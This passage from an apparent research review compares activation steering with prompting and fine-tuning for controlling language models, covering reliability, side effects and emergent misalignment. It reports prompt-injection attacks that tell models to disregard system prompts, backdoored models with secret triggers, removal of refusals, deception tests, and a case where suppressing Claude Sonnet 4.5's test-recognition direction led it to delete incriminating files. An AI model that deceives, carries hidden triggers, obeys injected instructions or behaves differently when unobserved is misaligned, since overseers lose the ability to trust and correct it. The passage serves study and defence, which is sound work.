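Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and its 2B and 9B versions are much smaller than the models that most people now use. The evidence on whether prompting works better as models improve is mixed. Prompting improved a great deal with the Gemini update and with the move from Gemma 2's 2B model to its 9B model. Bao and colleagues suggest that it has since stopped improving, because it scored no higher on the 32B Qwen model than on Gemma-2-9B. Its scores of about 1.5 on Gemma 3 suggest that it is still improving, but that test allowed answers six times as long, so the scores are not directly comparable.

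Yang and colleagues applied all the single-layer methods at layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model and halfway through the 9B model. This choice probably lowered some vectors' scores. On the 2B model, the RePS vector scored 0.756 at layer 10, compared with 0.698 for prompting, but only 0.606 at layer 20, compared with 0.731 for prompting. The choice can't have affected Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which steers at all layers and still had more side effects than prompting.

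The scores also come from a single judge, GPT-4o mini. When Wu, Arora and colleagues compared its ratings with those of five people, the correlation was 0.58, and the people agreed with one another no better. Errors of that size largely average out over 500 concepts, but they make small differences between methods hard to trust.

A larger problem is that the AxBench score rewards a method for making a model bring up a concept, such as apple trees, whether or not it is relevant. Developers don't need a model that does this, and an alignment goal such as honesty usually requires a model to change what it says only when the situation calls for it. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also criticises AxBench because its concepts come from autoencoder features, which are often very narrow, and because its test prompts are sampled at random rather than designed to bring out a particular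 concept.

Heyman and Vandeputte ran tests more relevant to alignment, steering three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. At steering strengths that kept the text as coherent as prompting did, their best method scored between 84 and 96 out of 100 for showing the trait, while prompting scored between 72 and 96. Mean-difference vectors scored between 29 and 35. But these tests add a bad trait, and the Llama 2 experiments had already shown that success in adding a trait is weak evidence of success in removing it.

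Wu, Yu and colleagues did test removal. They used prompts designed to make a model bring up a concept, and tried to keep the concept out with either a system prompt or a subtracted vector. The system prompt did better on every model, scoring 1.258 on the 27B Gemma 3 compared with 1.031 for the vector. Then, in a test with 20 simple rules that a program can check, they had the user tell the model to disregard the system prompt. The system prompt then scored 0.275 on the 27B model, or 0.135 when it came after the user's message, while the vector scored 0.734. Larger models were easier to attack this way because they were also better at following the attacker's instructions.

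Users can't countermand a vector, which gives steering a real advantage over prompting when users are hostile, but this may come with a large loss of capability. Bao and colleagues tested the opposite attack, in which user messages told the model to leave out the concept it was being steered towards. Prompting again held up worst. The vectors that held up best were applied at full strength to every token, a setting that had reduced arithmetic accuracy to less than 9%. Neither study attacked a fine-tuned model, although fine-tuning also leaves no written instruction for a user to override and is what most developers would use for this purpose.

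## How consistently steering works

The comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning mostly report averages over many inputs, which can hide failures. Suppose a vector against flattery makes 60 of 100 answers less flattering by 2 points each and the other 40 more flattering by 1 point each. Flattery falls by 0.8 points on average, even though the vector made 40 answers worse. A developer needs to know how common such failures are and whether they are predictable.

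### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues made the first systematic study of how consistently steering works. They computed mean-difference vectors for 40 sets of two-option questions, on subjects such as personality, sycophancy and corrigibility, and tested the vectors on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

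For each question, Tan and colleagues took the model's logit for the answer that shows the trait and subtracted its logit for the other answer. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results, whose slope is the steerability. For example, if the difference is −1 at strength −1, 1 at strength 0 and 3 at strength 1, the steerability is 2. When the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the trait less likely, and they call the input anti-steerable.

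Steerability varied widely from question to question for every trait. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. A vector unrelated to the trait would also move about half the inputs the wrong way, so some of these vectors may not have captured the trait. But in some datasets the slopes formed two clusters, one of them negative, which suggests that the vector had opposite effects on two kinds of question. A negative slope doesn't always change the answer. If adding the vector lowers the logit difference from 5 to 4, the probability of the intended answer falls only from 99.3% to 98.2%.

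Part of the variation came from the test format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training pairs so that the answer showing the trait was A as often as B, which keeps the letter out of the vector. The models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. It was B for one set of corrigibility questions and A for a set about the model's awareness of being a language model. Free-form answers have no letters, so this bias would not affect them. But much of the variation in other datasets had no known cause, and similar biases could exist in free-form text, where they would be harder to find.

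The team also changed the prompts, adding instructions to show more or less of the trait. Vectors that had worked on the original prompts usually still worked, though less well on average, especially on Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a drawback for alignment, because a developer most needs a vector to work when the model behaves unusually.

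### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer on both models, so the difficulty probably depends more on the trait or the examples than on the model. Braun looked for the cause in the training activations, using 36 datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat, and found two measurements that predict how reliable a steering vector will be.

One factor is how well the training pairs agree in direction. Braun measures this with the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the first section's example, the differences (3, 2) and (3, 6) average to (3, 4), and their similarities to that average are 0.94 and 0.98. The differences (9, 4) and (−3, 4) also average to (3, 4), but their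 similarities are 0.87 and 0.28. Braun's results suggest trusting the vector less when it comes from the second set, because it poorly describes what separates the answers in one of that set's pairs.

The other measurement is how far apart the two classes lie along the vector. In the same example, the flattering activations lie 4.8 and 5.2 units along it and the plain ones 1.4 and −1.4, so a single cut-off separates them. Braun found that steering was less reliable where the classes overlap, so that an answer with the trait and one without it can have the same position along the vector.

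A developer can compute both numbers before steering anything. They predict which traits will be hard to steer overall, but not which user requests steering will fail on. Braun tested them on one small model with two-option questions.

Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Rewording the examples is therefore unlikely to fix an unreliable vector. Braun concludes that a fixed vector is too simple for many traits, because the model doesn't represent them along a single line.

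### Tests closer to real use

A developer normally chooses a steering strength once and then has to live with it as users write unexpected things. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, imitate this by fixing the strength on one set of questions and keeping it fixed while they alter the prompts. They add a role for the model to play, reword the template around the question, or encode the text in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits. This table gives the average probability of the intended answer with mean-difference vectors:

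| Trait and model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, role added | Steered, new template | Steered, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 2 7B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Hallucination, Llama 2 13B | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hallucination, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Hallucination, Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Refusal, Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
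| Refusal, Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Refusal, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Refusal, Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Roles and templates had mixed effects. Adding a role removed 0.11 of the 0.19 gain from steering on hallucination in Llama 2 7B, but it raised the refusal score for three of the four models. Encoding the questions in Base64 brought every score close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two options. Models this small may not have been able to read the encoded questions, in which case the result is weak evidence about steering.

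Some methods failed even on unaltered prompts. For hallucination, using the direction of greatest variation as the steering vector lowered the probability of the intended answer on Llama 2 7B from 0.59 to 0.36. This supports Im and Li's warning that such a direction may not lead from one class to the other.

Ding and colleagues use the scores to pass or fail each method on control, on preserving the model's other abilities, and on robustness. For refusal, they report results for two methods on four models. All eight combinations failed on control, which requires a high score, a large enough gain and low variance. The mean-difference vector on Llama 2 7B failed despite raising the score from 0.65 to 0.77, so the result depends heavily on the thresholds they chose.

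Only one combination passed on robustness, and the pass is misleading. The test divides the worst score under altered prompts by the normal steered score. Mean-difference steering passed on Gemma 7B with 0.48/0.58, or 0.83, and failed on Llama 2 7B with 0.51/0.77, or 0.66. Llama failed despite having a higher worst score than Gemma, because its normal steered score was much higher.

A November 2026 test on a real safety problem gave a clearer negative result. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, whose creators have removed the refusal direction, because someone could add a backdoor to a model while removing its refusals. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their name.

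Harabor and colleagues steered 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion weights. A direction built from six questions that Anthropic had published for a probe that detects such models worked no better than random directions, and no single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

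### Steering only where it is needed

Supporters of adaptive steering blame much of this on applying the same push everywhere. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate that sets the strength separately for each token. For a fixed vector, the steered activation becomes

h' = h + g·a·v,

where g is between 0 and 1. The gate is a simple classifier at each layer, which the researchers train to tell activations on unwanted text, such as toxic sentences, from activations on neutral text. Its estimate that a token resembles the unwanted text serves as g. The researchers train it on the average activation of each example, because nobody has labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic.

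Other methods adapt in different ways. CAST, by Lee and colleagues, turns steering on or off depending on the input. MERA, by Hedström and colleagues, steers harder the farther the activation is from a classifier's boundary. AlphaSteer, by Sheng and colleagues, learns a transformation that depends on the activation and is meant to leave harmless requests unaffected. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that their gate reduced toxicity more than any of these three methods and preserved more of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues further improved the Astra edit, whose strength already depended on the activations, by keeping its direction and training a new vector to set the strength.

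Projection-based steering uses the steering direction itself to decide which tokens to change. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, train a classifier to separate activations on honest and dishonest answers and take its weights as the direction v, scaled to length one. The classifier's boundary is a point m on that line. For each token they compute the position p = v·h. If p is at least m, they leave the activation alone. If p is less than m, one of their two methods moves it to a target position s among the honest examples:

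h' = h + (s − p)v.

The other method reflects it across the boundary, at strength a:

h' = h + 2a(m − p)v.

Suppose the boundary is at 2 and the target at 5. Three tokens then move as follows, with an ordinary vector that adds 3 units for comparison:

| Position before | Fixed vector | Moved to target | Reflected (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.9 | 4.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| −1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

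The fixed vector moves the first token further than necessary and the third barely to the boundary. Reflection barely changes the second token, which was already almost on the right side.

Herbster and colleagues tested this on written answers from Llama 3.3 70B and repeated most results on Qwen3.6-27B. In their honesty test, the system prompt tells the model it made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructs it to deflect when the affected user asks. They used 50 such situations for training and 112 others for testing. At the best layers, all three kinds of steering brought Llama's honesty score to about 62 to 77 out of 100, with coherence between 87 and 89.

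The fixed vector did about as well as the adaptive methods on honesty, but it reduced the model's general abilities more, and small changes in layer or strength spoiled its effect. In longer conversations, it made the model repeat itself more. When the goal was compassion, the model's coherence declined over ten turns with the fixed vector but held up with the adaptive methods.

The adaptive methods did well on tests unlike the training situations. On MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy, moving tokens to the target raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and reflection raised it to 75.5%. In the game Among Us, where impostors win by deceiving the crew, steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the first method and 80% with the second. On AuditBench, an investigating agent tries to uncover behaviours that models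 have learned to hide. The agent succeeded about 80 to 90% of the time with these methods, compared with about 40% with the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool.

These results show that a vector can have a large effect across quite different tasks, which is strong evidence against the claim that steering is too brittle to use. They are weaker evidence against Tan and colleagues' findings because they too are averages. A MASK score of 81.2% doesn't show whether the remaining failures include questions the unsteered model answered honestly. An impostor can also lose at Among Us because it plays badly rather than because it is honest, and the target method, which had the larger effect in that game, also reduced Llama's general abilities under honesty steering. Llama's activations on ordinary text often fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the method changed many tokens it should have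 left alone.

Adaptive methods correct how far each token moves, but they still need a direction that suits the input. Herbster and colleagues cite work by Joad and colleagues in which different kinds of refusal involve distinct directions, and acknowledge that one vector may not be enough for some threats. Adding a gate can also cause failures, because the model gets no steering when the classifier misjudges the text.

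*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) avoids that problem by choosing which tokens to steer based on where they came from. It targets indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads a web page or file containing an attacker's instructions and obeys them. Russinovich subtracts a direction for following embedded instructions from every token that a tool returns, so there is no classifier for an attacker to fool. Russinovich uses a direction only if it passes tests of its effect and of how much it harms the model's abilities.

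Across five open models with 8 to 106 billion weights, this defence cut the success rate of new attacks from 21–100% to 0–17%. On the benchmark AgentDojo, the share of compromised runs fell from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. None of 2,052 human-written attacks from earlier tests succeeded. But an automated search for new ways to frame the instructions succeeded in 3 of 18 cases, and the defence only partly stopped attacks that insert a false detail, such as a different recipient, into an action the user requested.

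### Models that recover from steering

Models can also undo some of the effect of steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards unrelated sparse autoencoder features. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered towards a feature for body positions. It began writing about standing and sitting, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly correct explanation.

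Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time, and there were no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering. These figures include only recoveries that the model announces, so there may be others.

The steered model was probably restarting in response to the off-topic text it had already written, so the restarts don't show that it sensed the vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model. It is harder to explain in this way why the steered model stayed on topic better after its own restart than after an on-topic passage of the same length supplied by the researchers. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced restarts by 25%.

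McKenzie and colleagues say that the same tendency could protect a model from an attacker who tampers with its activations or interfere with steering meant to make it safer. Their experiment is better evidence for the protective effect, because they used irrelevant concepts at strengths that ruined most first attempts. Steering a model moderately towards honesty, by contrast, produces no obvious digression for it to correct. Still, instructions can strengthen the tendency. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. A developer who steers a model and also tells it to check its own work might therefore unintentionally weaken the steering.

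### Whether fine-tuning is more consistent

Tan et al. and Ding et al. tested only steering, so their results don't show that fine-tuning would move fewer inputs the wrong way. One reason to expect that it would, at least on inputs like the training data, is that fine-tuning gives extra weight to answers to which the model assigns low probability, while computing a mean-difference vector does not.

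The Llama 2 results for refusal fit this expectation. Fine-tuning moved the average probability of refusing to 0 or 1, so almost no questions can have gone the other way. The averages under steering were less extreme, so many questions could have. But those questions had the same format as the training data, and fine-tuning towards sycophancy failed even with matching formats.

Fine-tuning also has consistency problems outside its training data. Herbster and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues showing that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and that later fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it. They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad misbehaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice lowered its MASK honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. The honesty direction from the original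 model still worked on the fine-tuned one, raising the score to 79.4% when they moved tokens to the target.

Russinovich compared steering with other defences against prompt injection on the same task. On capable models, the defences that let fewer attacks through than steering either reduced the model's performance on legitimate tasks by 22 to 89% or fine-tuned its weights. Fine-tuning can therefore be more dependable for a developer who is free to retrain the model.

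## Side effects of steering and of fine-tuning

Changing one behaviour in a model usually changes others. A developer choosing between steering and fine-tuning needs to know which method changes other behaviours less for the same gain. Suppose either method can cut flattery by 20 points, but steering makes the model curt and fine-tuning makes its medical advice worse. The developer can weigh these harms only if someone has tested for both. Most research on side effects has looked at one method at a time.

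### How steering one behaviour changes others

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, listed 67 behaviours, such as taking initiative, giving examples and detecting harmful intent. They computed mean-difference vectors for these behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept those that reliably changed their target behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors respectively. They applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, which ranged from vague requests to coding problems and angry complaints. Another language model then scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The slope of a behaviour's score against steering strength shows how much the vector affects that behaviour.

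Between 33 and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, depending on the model. Steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of strengths. That range runs from subtracting the vector to adding it, so going from no steering to full strength would change the score by about half as much. Some effects were much larger. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards explaining policies clearly raised its initiative score by 1.09 points over the range. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the side effects.

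A single pattern, how much the model elaborates, accounts for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Vectors that make a model take more initiative also tend to make it explain more and give more examples, while vectors for brief answers do the opposite. But about half of the significant effects barely changed when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern from the data, so a developer can't avoid side effects just by controlling elaboration.

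The side effects of steering are often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

This asymmetry undermines the common check of comparing two steering vectors and expecting side effects if they point in similar directions. Similarity is symmetric, so the check can't predict that the effect of A on B will be positive and the effect of B on A negative. Even the best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

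Ong and colleagues' own forecasting method uses two different objects for each pair of behaviours: the steering vector for the behaviour the developer wants to change, and a linear probe that recognises the other behaviour in the activations a few layers later. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. For a steering vector v and a probe r, the forecast is

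(Wv)·r.

Suppose the vector for thoroughness is (1, 0), the vector for disclosing uncertainty is (0, 1), and W leaves vectors unchanged. These vectors are at right angles, so the similarity check predicts no side effect. But if the probe for disclosing uncertainty is (0.5, 1) and the probe for thoroughness is (1, −0.5), the forecast effect of thoroughness on disclosure is 0.5, and that of disclosure on thoroughness is −0.5.

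The probes and the matrix need only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers from each model, whereas measuring all the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered answers. Ong and colleagues tested the forecasts on vectors whose side effects the method had not used, and included only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes detected reliably. The correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain similarity. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect forecast would reach a correlation of only 0.83 to 0.91.

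The method is better at predicting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease than at finding the largest side effects. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted would be largest, it got the direction right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering, so knowing which ones they are is a better way to find the largest effects.

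A developer could therefore use the forecasts to decide what to test first, but not to skip testing. The judge's scores also call for caution. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the two sets of scores agreed closely enough to meet the study's standard on only four behaviours.

### Side effects on safety

Many of those 67 behaviours are matters of style. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released as SteeringControl, concentrate on behaviour related to safety. Their 18 datasets cover nine areas:

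- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias, such as agreeing with toxic statements about a group
- implicit bias, such as relying on stereotypes to answer a question
- hallucinations that contradict a text the model has been given
- hallucinations that nothing in the text or the training data supports
- social behaviour, including sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation
- reasoning
- honesty and factual accuracy
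- moral and political judgement

Researchers steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce each kind of bias and hallucination. To test how robust refusal is, they also steered the models to stop refusing. The five steering methods included adding mean-difference vectors, removing them, and adding the direction along which the training activations vary most.

The benchmark measures success as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. Raising the rate of answers without hallucinations from 60% to 70% scores 25%, because it gains 10 of the 40 available points. Siu and colleagues call side effects entanglement. To measure it, they square the change on every other dataset, average the squares and take the square root. Changes of 2, 0, 0 and −20 points give an entanglement of about 10. Improvements count as much as losses, so high entanglement means that steering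 had large effects on other datasets, which may be good or bad.

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% for every target. Social behaviour, moral judgement and political judgement changed most, and social behaviour worsened by up to 76%. Removing refusals often increased sycophancy and reduced accuracy on simple moral questions by up to 26%. The refusal results show what may happen when someone disables a safeguard, so they are weak evidence about the side effects of steering a model to be safer.

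The results for hallucination and bias are more relevant to alignment. Steering against hallucinations shifted the models' political views by as much as 28% to the left or 25% to the right. When the steering targeted hallucinations that contradict a given text, Gemma moved left and Llama moved right. Steering against bias achieved at most 20% of the possible improvement, yet it changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen. A developer who tested only reasoning and the target behaviour would have missed these side effects.

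Siu and colleagues normally rejected any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Without this filter, steering against refusals and hallucinations worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled. Applying the vector only to prompts that resembled the target kept most of the benefit with less entanglement. This worked poorly for bias, because the bias questions were so similar to ordinary prompts that the vector was applied too often. Even with this restriction, Llama became more explicitly biased and worse at moral questions when steered against contradicting a text.

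Li, Fastowski and colleagues found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) that steering a model for harmless aims can also weaken its refusal of harmful requests. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) also discusses this risk.

### What fine-tuning can damage

Fine-tuning has a longer record of similar problems. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training. Later work found that the choice of harmless examples also matters, according to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026).

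Fine-tuning on very little ordinary data may be enough to weaken a model's refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports on safety-trained models that initially complied with none of the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. After full fine-tuning on just 100 ordinary examples, they complied with more than half. This happened even with examples selected to conflict as little as possible with the safety training. Models whose refusals have weakened may still represent whether a request is harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that a linear predictor can still predict this from the activations.

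Fine-tuning a model on bad examples in one area can make it behave badly in others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. The researchers called this emergent misalignment and published their work in *Nature* in January 2026. Others have since produced it by training on bad medical advice, by using reinforcement learning that rewards cheating, and by training only a rank-1 LoRA.

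The most recent follow-up is *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a November 2026 benchmark by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues. They trained a LoRA for each combination of eight models and 13 datasets, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice was not tested on medical questions.

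Their main score is the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the increase that was possible. A rise from 20 to 60% scores 0.5. These are the averages over all 13 datasets, with changes in coherence and ability in percentage points:

| Model | Increase in bad behaviour | Change in coherent answers | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
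| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The two newest models were the least affected, which is encouraging but inconclusive. Most layers in Qwen3.8-27B replace ordinary attention with another mechanism, which the LoRAs did not modify, so the training may have had less effect. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.425 for deception despite its low average. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

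For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained further copies on the same prompts with good answers, and these copies showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. The damage from harmless fine-tuning evidently depends on the training method and on what the researchers measure, because another experiment found that 100 harmless examples can destroy refusals. That experiment changed all the weights, while Domingues and colleagues trained LoRAs, and their score covers much more than compliance with harmful requests.

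### Emergent misalignment from steering

Steering can produce a similar effect without changing any weights. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and ran the copy and the original on the same 6,000 programming requests. They subtracted the original's average activations from the copy's and added the difference to the original's activations as it answered harmful requests unrelated to the training. They counted the answers that were harmful and coherent.

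The rate was 0.32% at strength 1, 37.38% at strength 2.5, 12.78% at strength 3 and zero at strength 5. The fall at high strengths doesn't mean the model had become safe again, because at strength 5 its answers averaged 4 out of 100 for coherence and only four of 313 were coherent enough to count. An evaluator who tested only the weakest and strongest settings would have concluded that the vector was almost harmless.

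In a separate comparison at strength 3, the steered models gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned copies did. These are the rates on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
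| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more dangerous than the fine-tuning it was derived from. They add that the fine-tuned models' harmful answers contained more irrelevant code, which would make those answers less usable.

However, the design of the comparison favours that conclusion. At strength 1, the vector reproduces the average shift that fine-tuning caused at the steered layers, and the 27B model gave almost no harmful answers. The steered models in the table received three times that shift, but Cao and colleagues did not scale up the fine-tuning in the same way. The benchmarks also consist of openly harmful requests, so they mainly measure whether the model still refuses. Betley and colleagues were instead struck that their model gave harmful answers to innocent questions.

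Vectors made in the same way from a model trained on secure code had no comparable effect, so the danger comes from what the vector represents. Methods that turn LoRAs into steering vectors, such as Kunda and colleagues', may therefore carry any hidden fault in the training data into a model that never saw the data.

### Comparing the damage at the same gain

Steering's side effects generally grow with its strength, so a comparison with fine-tuning depends on the strength the researcher chooses. Suppose a vector at strength 2 reduces flattery by 10 points and the mathematics score by 1, while at strength 4 it reduces flattery by 20 points and the mathematics score by 6. A LoRA reduces flattery by 20 points and the mathematics score by 3. The vector looks less harmful than the LoRA at strength 2 but more harmful at strength 4. A fair comparison at a 10-point reduction in flattery would require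 running the LoRA at partial strength too, which researchers rarely do.

An operator can turn a harmful vector down or off, and very weak steering may do no harm. Yang and colleagues found that such steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the vector removed those gains or turned them into losses.

But the operator has to notice the harm first. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), researchers fixed the layer and strength of mean-difference vectors while protecting a chosen set of abilities. The vectors changed the target behaviour much more than control vectors did, but could still damage abilities outside that set.

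Damage from fine-tuning may be harder to notice, because training can make a model misbehave only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and good conversations. On the usual emergent misalignment questions, the rate of bad answers was at most 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. The researchers then told the models to format their answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data. The rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

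The trigger can be an ordinary topic of conversation. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The fine-tuned model scored as well as the original on TruthfulQA.

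Further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation didn't solve the problem in models that had learned to write insecure code. They could then pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code. Domingues and colleagues found that the standard questions can also miss broader changes. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero for misalignment on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the new benchmark's scale.

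A fixed steering vector is less likely to contain such a hidden rule, because it makes the same addition whatever the text. Later layers may still respond to that addition differently in different contexts. Conditional steering has less of this advantage.

The largest studies of side effects don't show whether steering or fine-tuning does less damage. Ong et al. and Siu et al. tested no fine-tuned models, while Domingues et al. and Dubiński et al. measured only the effects of training. The studies also used different models and tests, so entanglement scores aren't comparable with emergent misalignment scores.

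SteerScope is the broadest direct comparison of steering with fine-tuning. Its tests in languages other than English suggest that simple vectors are less reliable than LoRA outside the conditions that produced them. On Gemma-2-2B, a mean-difference vector reduced relevance by 0.61 points out of 2 in the other languages, more than twice as much as in English. The reduction from LoRA was just over half again as large as in English, and the reduction from Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method was about a fifth larger.

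*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) introduces SKOP, which steers the vectors that attention uses to choose which earlier tokens to read, and compares it with LoRA fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B. Both methods used the same small sets of examples to make the model more truthful. SKOP improved truthfulness more at every dataset size and kept the model's general abilities close to their original level, while LoRA damaged them more as it trained on more examples. Developers need comparisons like this, but this one covers only one model and one behaviour.

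*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reports that weight edits often carried over to new situations better than activation steering did. But it tests only one kind of activation steering and leaves out vectors that developers apply during training to prevent unwanted traits. It also measures side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, which can't detect changes such as the shift in answer length that dominated Ong and colleagues' results.

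## What a successful steering vector shows about a model

When Anthropic suppressed its Testing vs. Conversation direction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files that it had otherwise refused to delete. Concluding that the model had refused because it recognised a test assumes that the direction represents test recognition. For that to be true, activations along the direction must vary with whether the model recognises a test, and later layers must use that information when nobody is steering. Supporters who call steering safer than fine-tuning because it flips one known flag make the same assumption. But a vector can steer a model well without meeting these conditions.

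### One vector for four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the assumption with two experiments. In one, Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers a model for four tasks, one of which is writing negative text. The vector steers for each task at a different strength, and at that strength it does not steer for the others. In the other experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but whose sum steers for a third, unrelated task.

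These results contradict two parts of the linear representation hypothesis, as Chris Olah of Anthropic described it in 2024. "Intensity as scaling" means moving further along a direction gives more of the same feature. "Composition as addition" means a model represents two features together by adding their vectors, so it represents informal feedback as the vector for feedback plus the vector for informality.

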